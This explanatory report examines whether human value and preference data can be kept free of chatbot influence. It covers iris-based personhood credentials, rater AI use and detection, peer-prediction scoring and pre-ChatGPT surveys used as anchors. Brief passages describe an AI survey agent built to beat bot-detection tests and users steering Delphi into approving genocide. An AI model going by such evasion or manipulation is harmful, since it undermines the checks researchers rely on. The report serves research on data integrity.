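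The best-known working system of this kind is World ID, built by Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. To enrol, a person looks into a metal sphere called an Orb, which photographs their irises and converts the pattern into a numerical code. If the code doesn't match anyone already enrolled, the person gets a World ID, and their phone stores a secret key.

When a site asks for proof, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof shows that the key belongs to someone on the list of enrolled people, but not which one. In the system's basic design, the phone also produces a different number for each site, which stays the same across visits so the site can recognise a repeat visitor.

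By spring 2025 the company had counted about 12 million people verified with an Orb. These potential contributors are a large group but not a very representative one. Some people and governments also object to giving a company iris data. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency temporarily ordered the company to stop collecting it.

A World ID proves that a unique person enrolled, but not that this person wrote what the account posts. They could paste in a chatbot's essay, or lend or sell access to the account. Adler and colleagues suggest using personhood credentials to show that an AI agent acts for a real person, in which case an AI-written message could carry a valid credential.

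The main benefit for value data would be limiting how much each person could submit. If a developer accepted ten essays per credential, one person could still submit chatbot essays, but only ten.

### What the methods prove and cost

| Method | What it shows | What it leaves open | Cost to the writer | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content credential | Certain software signed this text and these statements, and neither has changed | Whether the statements are true | Supporting software | Low to high, depending on the details included |
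| Credential with a named signer | A named person authorised or took part in the work | Who chose the words | Supporting software and proof of identity | High, since the name travels with the file |
| Writing log | Someone or something entered the text in a certain order, with certain pauses | Whether it came from another screen | Writing in a tracked editor | High if shared, since it can expose deleted drafts |
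| Human Authored mark | An identified author accepted legal liability for a promise | Whether the promise is true | Free or $10 per book | Moderate, through an identity check and public registration |
| World ID | The account belongs to a unique enrolled person | Who or what wrote the text | A visit to an Orb | An iris scan, but no name |

Privacy could matter a great deal to people writing honestly about contested moral questions. A nurse, for example, might not want her employer to read her views on assisted dying. WITNESS's *Reclaiming trust together* (2026) warns that the records, certificates and identity statements used to authenticate content can also expose the people who made it.

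In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) quotes a scenario from a WITNESS report on this risk. A filmmaker's software attaches her account details to every file by default. When she sends a press freedom group an anonymous clip of a labour dispute, her name goes with it. Even if the files carried no name, someone could identify their maker by combining the times, places and devices recorded across months of work.

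Writers could sign anonymously instead. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, considers a photographer who wants to show that they work for a news agency without even the agency being able to identify them. A hospital or professional association could similarly vouch for the nurse without naming her. But anonymity weakens the legal promise, because nobody can sue a signer they can't identify.

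### One essay, from the keyboard to a training set

A writer could combine all these methods. The nurse logs in with a World ID, turns on a writing log, and spends 100 minutes on her essay. She signs a promise that no model wrote any of it. Her editor exports the essay with a content credential that includes the promise and a summary of the log.

She sends the essay to a local newspaper, whose editor changes the headline and corrects a comma. The edited text no longer matches the old hash. If the newspaper's software supports the standard, it can create a new record that refers to the nurse's original and lists the changes. If it doesn't, the published essay has no valid credential, although she wrote nearly every character of it.

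A developer's program later finds the page. It checks the signature and the hash before extracting the text, confirms that the log summary shows mostly typed text, and adds the essay to an anchor. The developer now has good evidence that a unique person owns the account and that the newspaper disclosed its changes. The developer also knows that nobody has altered the essay since it was published.

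The developer has to trust the nurse's word about where the sentences typed into the editor came from. If a second contributor typed out a chatbot's essay from a phone over the same 100 minutes, with some pauses and corrections, and signed the same promise, the developer would receive the same set of proofs. The later steps protect the contributor's first statement from tampering but don't make it more likely to be true.

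The share of proofs that are false depends on how many honest and dishonest people use them. Of the million pages in the earlier examples, people wrote 650,000 and models wrote 350,000. If 2% of the human pages carry a proof of authorship and 0.1% of the AI pages carry a false one, the developer gets 13,000 human pages and 350 AI pages, so AI wrote 2.6% of the result. If 1% of the AI pages carry false proofs, the AI share rises to 21%.

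These percentages are invented, but false proofs would probably become more common if companies started paying for certified text. In this example, the method also discards 98% of the human pages, including those by people who can't or won't provide proof, while a detector keeps nearly all the human pages.

### Has anyone built a training set this way?

It is unclear whether any training corpus includes text because it carries one of these proofs. Pages in large public corpora such as FineWeb and Nemotron-CC are mostly selected for quality. Some credentials are meant to keep text out of training. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, describes an add-on to C2PA that lets publishers state that they don't want their work used for AI training. The European Commission has been assessing this add-on as one way to opt out.

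The number of books with the Human Authored mark gives a rough idea of how much text could be available. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, reports that 3,000 Guild members certified 5,000 titles during the trial period. If the average book has 80,000 words, that comes to about 530 million tokens, or 0.2% of what talkie's developers used for pretraining. That would be plenty for fine-tuning, but many of the books may be fiction, and the mark doesn't give AI companies permission to use any of them.

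A developer who needed only a few thousand essays could have people write them in a supervised room without phones or internet access, as in an exam. At 100 minutes each, 5,000 essays would take about 8,300 hours. If the writer, the room and the supervisor together cost $60 an hour, the total would be about $500,000, which a large AI company could afford. Supervision would provide the evidence of authorship that the nurse's log and signature don't, though writers could still repeat opinions they had picked up from a chatbot.

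## Can paid raters be kept from using language models?

AI companies already pay large numbers of people to judge model answers, and some have used a chatbot to do it. In September, the news site 404 Media reported that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). Cox spoke to three contractors and saw internal documents; according to one of them, some projects have more than ten thousand people. Nobody has published the number of dismissals, but one contractor said that people "are let go for it all the time".

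Cox (2026) had described some of this work a week earlier in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*. Contractors read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, and rate and critique several ChatGPT answers. One aim is to make ChatGPT flatter its users less, so the ratings directly affect its values.

Under the internal rules, contractors who check other contractors' work may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because detectors "are not reliable". They are supposed to judge the overall pattern instead, looking for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. They are also not supposed to tell a contractor what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. A total ban on detectors seems too strict for long English prose, but a rater's comment may be only a sentence or two, and detectors make more mistakes on short texts.

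Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, which supplies such contractors. Mercor replied that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule.

Such checks can catch many raters who paste in a chatbot's text, but they are much weaker when a rater only has to click on the better of two answers, which is the usual form of preference data.

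### How many paid workers use AI?

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023) gave the first well-known estimate. The researchers paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on older human summaries and on summaries written by ChatGPT, and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the 46 new summaries, which is a small sample. A month later, in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific, a platform for recruiting paid study participants, and estimated that about a third had used a model.

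Later studies of more typical tasks found less AI use on Prolific. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in mid-2025. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. These were 8% of participants on Prolific but 84% on Mechanical Turk. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, examined the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants. About 9% had submitted text that they apparently hadn't typed, although the researchers had tried to deter this.

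The strongest evidence comes from people who let researchers read their ChatGPT histories. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the histories of 408 regular ChatGPT users to the times of their 712,930 Prolific submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, and the researchers detected no increase over more than three years. About 68% of the workers had used it for a submission at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

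| Study | Platform | Task | Evidence of AI use | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | Summarising medical abstracts | Trained classifier | 33–46% of summaries |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, July 2023 | Prolific | Same | Trained classifier | 33–35% of summaries |
| Xu and Malkin, 2025 | Mechanical Turk | Privacy survey | Pasting and admissions | 84% of people |
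| Xu and Malkin, 2025 | Prolific | Same | Same | 8% of people |
| Asher and colleagues, 2025 | Prolific | Three behavioural studies | Keystrokes | About 9% of people |
| Sehgal and colleagues, 2022–2026 | Prolific | More than 127,000 studies | ChatGPT histories | 1% of submissions |

The 1% figure could be too low because it omits other chatbots, which three-quarters of these workers also used, or too high because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT every week. The remaining differences on Prolific are mostly due to the task. A model can easily summarise a medical paper, which is hard work for a person, while many online studies ask for only a few quick choices. OpenAI's contractors do some of both, so none of these figures reliably estimates how many of them use AI.

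### Programs that take surveys alone

A program can also complete a whole survey without a person. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that took on an invented person's background and gave answers consistent with it. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, questions researchers use to catch bots and inattentive people.

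That result shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing one survey is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a platform that tracks its members over time. Two of them have worked for or advised Prolific.

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents. They flagged 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on any other platform. The flagged responses looked more like the work of conventional scripts than of language models. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood objects, in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that outsiders can't test the tool.

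An independent study found a similar ranking. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave 12 tests to 211 people in person and kept the five that people rarely failed but AI programs often failed. On Prolific, 6% of respondents failed at least one, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. On Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers in July 2026, 41% failed at least one.

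The team also asked an expert who knew all the tests to build a program to beat them. The tests never caught it, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so cheating this way on low-paying surveys would lose money. Rating work can pay much better. The International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) mentions reports of more than $50 an hour on some assignments. At $50 an hour, 22.5 minutes would earn almost $19, so the cost of running such a program would not be much of a deterrent.

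### Do rules and blocked pasting work?

Veselovsky and colleagues tested deterrents on 720 people who summarised medical abstracts. Some saw a request not to use AI. For others, the page blocked copying and pasting or showed the abstract as an image. Xu and Malkin later tried blocking on Mechanical Turk.

| Deterrent | Platform | Estimated AI use without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Prolific | 28% | 24% |
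| Blocked pasting | Prolific | 28% | 24% |
| Abstract shown as an image | Prolific | 28% | 22% |
| Direct request and blocked pasting | Prolific | 28% | 16% |
| Blocked pasting | Mechanical Turk | 84% | At least 27% |

The request changed what people admitted more than what they did. The share who said they had used ChatGPT fell from 16% without the request to 3% with it, while the classifier's estimate fell by only four percentage points. These figures are rough because each group had only about 80 people, but they suggest that such a request can lead people to hide their AI use as well as reduce it. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged none of them for using it, compared with four out of 50 without the request.

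A rule is also weak if nobody enforces it. Among AI-assisted submissions to studies that explicitly banned AI, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 for which the researchers running the study had decided whether to pay. The researchers had paid for all 60. Mercor's threat of dismissal is a stronger penalty, but it still depends on catching people.

Blocking pasting can lead people to give other kinds of bad answers. In Xu and Malkin's test, 29% of respondents wrote something irrelevant or gave answers such as "yes" to questions that needed an explanation. Another 14% had no keystroke record, perhaps because they had disabled the code that blocked pasting. Showing text as an image has probably lost most of its effect since 2023, because chatbots can now read screenshots.

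### What can a platform detect?

A platform can allow pasting and record it instead of blocking it. The survey page logs keystrokes, pasted text and switches to other windows, which can show that a 70-word answer appeared all at once. Retyping a chatbot's answer leaves a less obvious trace, as it does in the writing logs for essays.

Speed is a less reliable sign of AI use than the guidance for OpenAI's reviewers implies. The people Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Human judgement did better: of the people two researchers suspected after reading the answers, 80% had also been flagged for pasting or had admitted using AI. But nobody knew for certain who had used it, so this figure measures agreement between methods rather than accuracy.

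Prolific, which sells researchers access to participants, offers two automatic checks. According to its *How do I prevent AI generated responses in my study?*, one looks for programs answering any type of question. The other looks for people using a chatbot, but it works only on questions with written answers and examines behaviour rather than wording.

In Prolific's own tests, 98.7% of the people flagged by the second check had used outside text, and the check wrongly flagged 0.6% of honest answers (Prolific's *What is an authenticity check?*). The first figure depends on how common cheating is. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 submissions are AI-assisted. Even if the check catches all 1,000, it will also flag about 594 honest ones, so 37% of the flags will be wrong. If 8,000 are AI-assisted, about 6% of the flags will be wrong. A developer who dismisses every flagged rater could lose many honest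 people when cheating is rare.

The check for programs made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch. With so few human surveys, the check could still wrongly flag as many as about 2.4% of surveys completed by people.

Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, describes "bank-grade ID verification" and more than 50 checks before people can join. These make it harder for one person to run many accounts, but as with a World ID, the holder of a verified account can still sell it or answer with a chatbot's help. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher named Litman found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker accounts for sale.

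Because a few workers account for most AI use, it may help to judge workers over many tasks instead of one answer at a time. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, removing the heaviest 5% of users would have cut AI assistance from 1% to 0.4% of submissions. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting widely for a first study, then inviting only the people who gave good data to the main one. For value data, the difficulty is defining "good" in a way that doesn't also select for certain opinions.

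### A click leaves almost no trace

When a contractor has to explain why one ChatGPT answer is better than another, a reviewer can examine the explanation. If the contractor only has to choose between answer A and answer B, they can show both to a chatbot on a phone and click on its choice. The company receives only a letter, so a reviewer has no text to examine. The company could track whether contractors leave the page, but Xu and Malkin found that this produced many false positives and false negatives, and it wouldn't detect the use of a phone.

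About 53% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved questions that asked for a choice, a rating or another restricted answer. Prolific's check for chatbot use doesn't cover such questions. In 55% of the assisted submissions, AI answered questions about the worker's own attitudes, preferences or judgements, which are what a value anchor is meant to record.

Even raters who make the final choice themselves can repeat a model's view. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators, some of whom saw a model's suggested label before choosing their own. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers used those labels to grade a model, its score on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who tested a model's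 values against such labels would be partly comparing the model with itself.

### Scoring raters against each other

Peer prediction is one method that can work when raters answer by clicking. It scores raters by how well their answers match other people's, so nobody needs to know the right answer. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to detect people who copy a model.

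The company has a model answer the same questions as the raters. It then groups the questions by the model's answer and, within each group, calculates:

score = how often two raters agree on the same question − how often they agree across two different questions

Suppose raters choose between a cautious and a frank answer to each user's question. On questions where the company's model chooses the cautious answer, careful raters choose it 60% of the time. Two careful raters both choose the cautious answer on 48% of these questions and both choose the frank one on 28%, so they agree on 76%. If each rater answered a different question from this set, their choices would match by chance 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Their score is the difference, 0.76 − 0.52 = 0.24.

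A rater who copies answers from the company's model always chooses the cautious answer in this group. Those answers match a careful rater's 60% of the time, whether the two are answering the same question or different ones, so the score is zero.

| Pair of raters | Agree on the same question | Agree across different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful raters | 76% | 52% | 0.24 |
| A careful rater and a copier | 60% | 60% | 0 |
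| Two copiers using the company's model | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Two copiers using another model, which prefers the cautious answer 80% of the time | 100% | 68% | 0.32 |

The company must group the questions, because pooling them would reward copying. Suppose there were an equal number of questions for which the model preferred the frank answer, with the percentages reversed. If the company pooled all the questions, two copiers would score 0.5 and two careful raters only 0.26.

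As the last row shows, the main weakness is that if many raters copy a model the company hasn't included, their shared answers look like human agreement. Zhang, Pang and colleagues found the same problem in real data. Their method worked when it used the same model as the cheating raters, but when it used a different one, it often left too much of the similarity between those raters' answers unexplained.

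They tested the method by replacing some real raters with simulated cheats. Up to a fifth of raters copied GPT-4, while other cheats clicked at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. On data comparing two chatbot answers, a randomly chosen real rater outscored a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for the four alternative methods. The method is useful for deciding whose work to examine, but not accurate enough to justify dismissing someone. People who form their own opinion and then mix it with a chatbot's answer are much harder to detect.

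The method has a further problem with value data because it treats raters as broadly alike. An honest person with unusual moral views will agree with few others and may score as badly as a cheat. Someone who sincerely agrees with the model on everything may score just as badly. A company could reduce the problem for people with unusual views by comparing them with others who share their background, if it had enough such raters.

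### Supervision and its cost

Supervised sessions like those suggested for essays would prevent most AI use, even if the task needs only a click, but there is little direct evidence for rating work. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues used in-person sessions to measure how often honest people fail AI tests, not how much supervision reduces cheating.

The cost is probably manageable for an anchor. At three minutes each, 100,000 comparisons, about the number that brought two families of reward models close together in earlier research, would take 5,000 hours. That would cost $75,000 at the $15 an hour that Xu and Malkin paid, $250,000 at $50 an hour, and $300,000 if the rater, room and supervisor together cost $60 an hour, as in the essay example. Peer prediction would double the cost of unsupervised ratings because it needs at least two people to answer each question.

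Gordon and colleagues found that platforms with their own participant panels charged more than marketplaces that resell access to other companies' panels, but cost less for each response of acceptable quality.

Paying more doesn't necessarily reduce AI use. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, AI assistance was more common on better-paid and longer tasks, perhaps because these were harder. Workers who completed more studies per day were no more likely to use AI, which is weak evidence that people don't use it mainly to get through more work. In a survey of Prolific participants described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the most common reason for using it was needing help to express their thoughts. A company could meet that need by accepting clumsy English or spoken answers, which wouldn't make the opinions any worse.

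### Human ratings can still be poor

A contractor who had trained models for several AI companies told Cox they had sometimes chosen the worst answers on purpose to sabotage the models, and at other times had chosen at random. No AI detector would catch this, because the person did the work without AI, and supervision might not catch it either.

One such rater among hundreds probably does little harm. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the preference labels to halve the signal that a reward model learned. But the usual accuracy measure hardly changed, so a developer relying on it might not notice a much larger group of careless or hostile raters.

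Raters who copy a model can exaggerate a preference in the data, whereas random clicking weakens it. In the earlier example, careful raters prefer the cautious answer 60% of the time. If 5% of raters click at random, the overall figure falls to 59.5%. If 5% copy the company's model instead, it rises to 62%, and the next model learns a slightly exaggerated preference for caution. At Sehgal and colleagues' rate of 1%, the figure would be 60.4%, a small bias that could accumulate over many rounds.

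How people answer may currently matter more than whether a few of them use AI. Gordon and colleagues found that differences in human data quality between types of platform had an effect several times larger than that of AI programs or AI-assisted answers. Wu secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed, which suggests that many raters had no firm preference.

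Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that raters often make up an opinion on the spot because the task requires one, especially on questions about values. Removing the most inconsistent raters from existing data changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A developer building an anchor could ask each rater some questions twice, weeks apart, and give less weight to answers that change. But some raters who change their answers may be torn about a hard moral question, and dropping them would make public opinion look more settled than it is.

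## Can old surveys and moral datasets serve as fixed reference points?

Interviewers asked people about right and wrong long before chatbots existed, so developers who use these survey records know that no respondent answered with a chatbot's help. Many of the records are free to download. The best of these surveys can help developers detect changes in a model's values, but they make a poor training target. Moral datasets from the same period are harder to use, mainly because current models have probably trained on them.

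### The World Values Survey

In a probability survey, researchers select people at random from a whole population, so they can calculate how much the results may differ from the population's by chance. They can't do this for web text, because nobody knows how the people who wrote it differ from those who didn't.

The World Values Survey has asked people about family, religion, politics and morality since 1981, repeating many questions from one wave to the next. For its seventh wave, officially dated 2017 to 2022, it set a minimum effective sample of 1,200 people in most countries, 1,000 in those with under two million inhabitants, and 1,500 in large, diverse ones such as China and Brazil. With 1,200 people, the margin of error is about three percentage points for a result of 50% and about four points for a change between two such surveys.

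Most of the interviews were face to face, but Canada and the Netherlands used only web questionnaires, and the United States used the web and the telephone. The difference mattered little before ChatGPT, but in later waves web respondents could have a model answer for them, as some paid survey participants already do.

Nearly all of the seventh wave predates ChatGPT. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) notes that the data files include some national surveys from 2023, and European Values Study's *new dataset versions* lists India's survey as one of them. A developer with a strict cutoff could exclude the 2023 surveys.

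The eighth wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024 in Canada and Thailand, and its organisers aim to cover more than 80 countries by the end of 2026. A year after the start, the World Values Survey (2025) was still recruiting lead researchers, and teams in Germany, Mexico and several other countries were still raising money. These surveys are expensive, and the British round alone received a £1 million grant, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* from the Policy Institute at King's. National teams see the data before the public does, and in July 2026 *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) still treated the seventh wave as the newest available. The European Values Study, a related survey, started a new round in December 2025, according to its *Survey 2026*.

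The new wave will help researchers measure how outdated the seventh has become, but it can't replace the seventh as an anchor free of AI influence, because face-to-face interviews can rule out answers written by AI but not answers influenced by it. Face-to-face samples also need correcting. For example, WVS Indonesia lists 1,370 women and 928 men in its new sample, so analysts will have to give the men's answers more weight.

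### From a survey to a test

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built the best-known test of this kind in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). Their dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of the American public, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For each question, they recorded the probability a model gave to each answer letter and compared this distribution with the percentages of people who chose each answer.

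"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" found that, on most topics, nine language models agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. Post-training on human feedback made the match worse. One OpenAI model's answers gave President Biden an approval rating above 99%.

GlobalOpinionQA extends the method to other countries. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) combined 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey and gave them to an Anthropic model. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy. Prompting the model to answer like a Russian often brought its answers closer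 to Russian opinion, but could also produce a caricature. With that prompt, it chose "unacceptable" 74% of the time when asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, compared with about 31% of actual Russians.

The same questions can test reward models. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) ran OpinionQA on seven open reward models. These models best matched the views of people from the American South and people with less formal education, whereas Santurkar and colleagues had found that post-training moved chatbots towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. A developer looking for the source of a drift would therefore want to test both the reward model and the chatbot.

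### Working out a score

Suppose a survey asks how often assisted dying is acceptable, and 10% of people answer "never", 30% "rarely", 40% "sometimes" and 20% "always". A model's probabilities for the same answers are 0%, 10%, 80% and 10%.

OpinionQA uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of moving needed to turn one distribution into the other. Here it takes three moves:

- 10% of answers move two steps, from "never" to "sometimes": 0.1 × 2 = 0.2
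- 20% move one step, from "rarely" to "sometimes": 0.2 × 1 = 0.2
- 10% move one step, from "always" to "sometimes": 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

The total is 0.5. The largest possible distance on a four-point scale is 3, which would mean moving everyone from one end to the other, so the normalized distance is 0.5/3, or 0.167. Santurkar and colleagues subtract this from 1 to get an alignment score, here 0.833, and average the scores over all the questions.

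GlobalOpinionQA uses a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answers. If everyone in a survey chose "never", a model that always answered "rarely" would score as badly as one that always answered "always". The example above scores about 0.61 on this measure instead of 0.83, so results from the two tests aren't comparable.

A single distance can also come from very different answers:

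| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Always | Distance from survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% | |
| Model A | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.167 |
| Model B | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.167 |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.100 |

Model A's answers leave out most of the disagreement in the survey, while Model B's double the share of people at the permissive end. If a developer replaced A with B, the distance from the survey wouldn't change, even though the model's answers would have changed a lot.

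Random guessing beats both models here because opinion is fairly evenly spread. This may explain why ada, an early OpenAI model without post-training, matched all five political groups in OpinionQA, from very conservative to very liberal, better than any of the other eight models. Ada is unlikely to have represented everyone well. *GYROval* (2026) cites research by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in which models' survey answers looked close to random after a correction for the order and labels of the options. Liu, Kaneko and Chu report an average score of 0.862 for GPT-5 on the World Values Survey, which is hard to interpret without knowing what random guessing would score on the same questions.

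They also obtained GPT-5's answers differently, by asking it to write out a percentage for each option, which works with chatbots that don't reveal their probabilities. But this method tests what a model knows about public opinion, not what advice it would give. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites earlier research in which models that described a group's opinions well often failed to reproduce them when answering one question at a time.

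### How far do wording and format move the answers?

Small changes in how a survey question is presented can shift a model's answers by more than human answers differ between countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five large models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for a number instead of the full text of an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, average human answers varied between countries with a standard deviation of 0.114, and the format changes often shifted the models' answers by more than that.

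Leaving out a neutral option can matter as much. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria, and treated the choices as preferences. When Khan and colleagues later let a model say it was indifferent, the earlier study's main findings did not hold up.

Researchers also have to decide how to get an answer from the model. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) measured the average squared difference between people's answers and those of four small open models. When the Mistral model reasoned before answering and Libovický averaged many attempts, its answers differed from Americans' by 0.022, about the usual difference between two Western countries. When he took only its most likely response, the difference rose to 0.188, almost three times the difference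 between Germany and Iran.

In the first of those results, the Mistral model matched the average American on many separate questions, but it didn't resemble any group of Americans because its answers didn't fit together the way people's do. In human surveys, for example, those who want a larger role for religion may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these links between answers across countries and found distances of 0.64 to 0.95. The Mistral model's distance from Americans was 1.62.

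Real users seldom ask multiple-choice questions. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models took different positions when they could answer freely, and that these positions changed again when the researchers paraphrased the question. *GYROval* describes a continuing dispute over whether forced-choice questions make cultural differences between answers look larger or smaller.

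Most of these experiments used models that are now old or small, so current models may answer more consistently. Even so, a developer comparing this year's model with last year's has to keep the wording and settings identical for both, and should ask several versions of each question. Otherwise the developer could mistake the effect of a changed prompt for a change in the model's values.

### Moral datasets from before ChatGPT

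Surveys ask about broad attitudes, such as whether divorce is justifiable. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers also collected millions of judgements about particular actions.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built ETHICS (2020), in which a model judges short scenarios on justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. Social Chemistry 101 (2020), by Maxwell Forbes and colleagues, collects rules of thumb, for example that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues took the stories in Scruples (2020) from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The Moral Machine, a website Edmond Awad and colleagues described in 2018, asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

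In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues merged several such collections into the Commonsense Norm Bank and used it to train Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts on any situation a user types in.

| Dataset | Task | Size | Who judged | How early models did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judge scenarios | Over 130,000 examples | Paid online workers, and Reddit users for longer stories | About 71% for the best model |
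| Social Chemistry 101 | Write and classify social rules | 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations | Paid online workers | No single score |
| Scruples | Predict whom readers will blame | 32,000 stories with 625,000 judgements | Reddit users | Well below the estimated maximum |
| Moral Machine | Choose whom a car should spare | About 40 million decisions | Volunteers who visited the site | No correct answers |
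| Commonsense Norm Bank | Judge actions and statements | 1.7 million judgements | Mostly the same kinds of people as above | 92% for Delphi, 52% for GPT-3 |

The scores come from the datasets' creators and describe models that are long obsolete. Current models would probably do much better. Even at the time, GPT-3's score on the Norm Bank rose to about 84% with carefully designed prompts, so its failure was partly due to how the researchers prompted it.

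ETHICS and Scruples treat disagreement in opposite ways. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided ambiguous cases in ETHICS, and kept a longer Reddit story only if at least 95% of voters agreed. A model could therefore change its position on euthanasia or eating meat without lowering its ETHICS score. The test is better suited to checking that a model still condemns obvious cruelty. Scruples records how the votes split, so it could reveal that a model had become more certain than people are, but its voters were whoever happened to read the forum. The Moral Machine covers 233 countries and territories, but its respondents had to choose between two outcomes in a dilemma that hardly anyone will face.

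Delphi's verdicts were easy to change, which weakens the case for using the model itself as an anchor, even though it learned from human judgements before ChatGPT and can judge situations that no dataset includes. Soon after it went online in October 2021, users found that it would approve of genocide if they added that this made everybody happy.

### Has the model seen the test?

Anyone can download these datasets, and the Reddit threads behind some of them are on the open web. A model that scores 95% on ETHICS may have learned to judge the scenarios, or its training data may have included the answers. The five collections also predate October 2022, so a training corpus frozen at that date could still contain the data meant to test the model.

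Survey results also leak into training data. The World Values Survey and Pew publish their questions and results, and a model that has memorized a table can reproduce a country's percentages perfectly. Memorization would inflate the score on a knowledge benchmark too, but it is worse for an anchor, because the model's advice could drift while the memorized answers kept its score high.

Developers can estimate how much memorization raises a model's score by writing new items of the same kind and difficulty and having people similar to the original respondents judge them. If a model gets 92% on the public items and 80% on the new ones, memorization probably explains much of the 12-point gap. Searching the training data for exact copies of the test items takes less work, but it would miss paraphrases and discussions of the answers.

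### What people answered and what an AI ought to do

GlobalOpinionQA includes a Pew question about whether men make better business executives than women. If most people in a country said they do, that wouldn't mean a model should advise companies there to promote men. A survey records people's answers, and no calculation on those answers can establish that they are right.

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) add several practical objections in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*. Samples miss some people, some respondents refuse sensitive questions, and others tend to agree with whatever they are asked or pick the first option. A larger sample doesn't remove these errors, and once a model has been trained on them, they are hard to separate from the rest of what it learned.

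People also break rules they accept. Nearly everyone agrees that someone who prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z, yet in experiments people often choose inconsistently. A model trained on their choices would copy the mistakes. Rodemann and colleagues also object that a chatbot's earlier answers can shift the judgements its developer collects next. Judgements collected before ChatGPT avoid that problem but none of the others.

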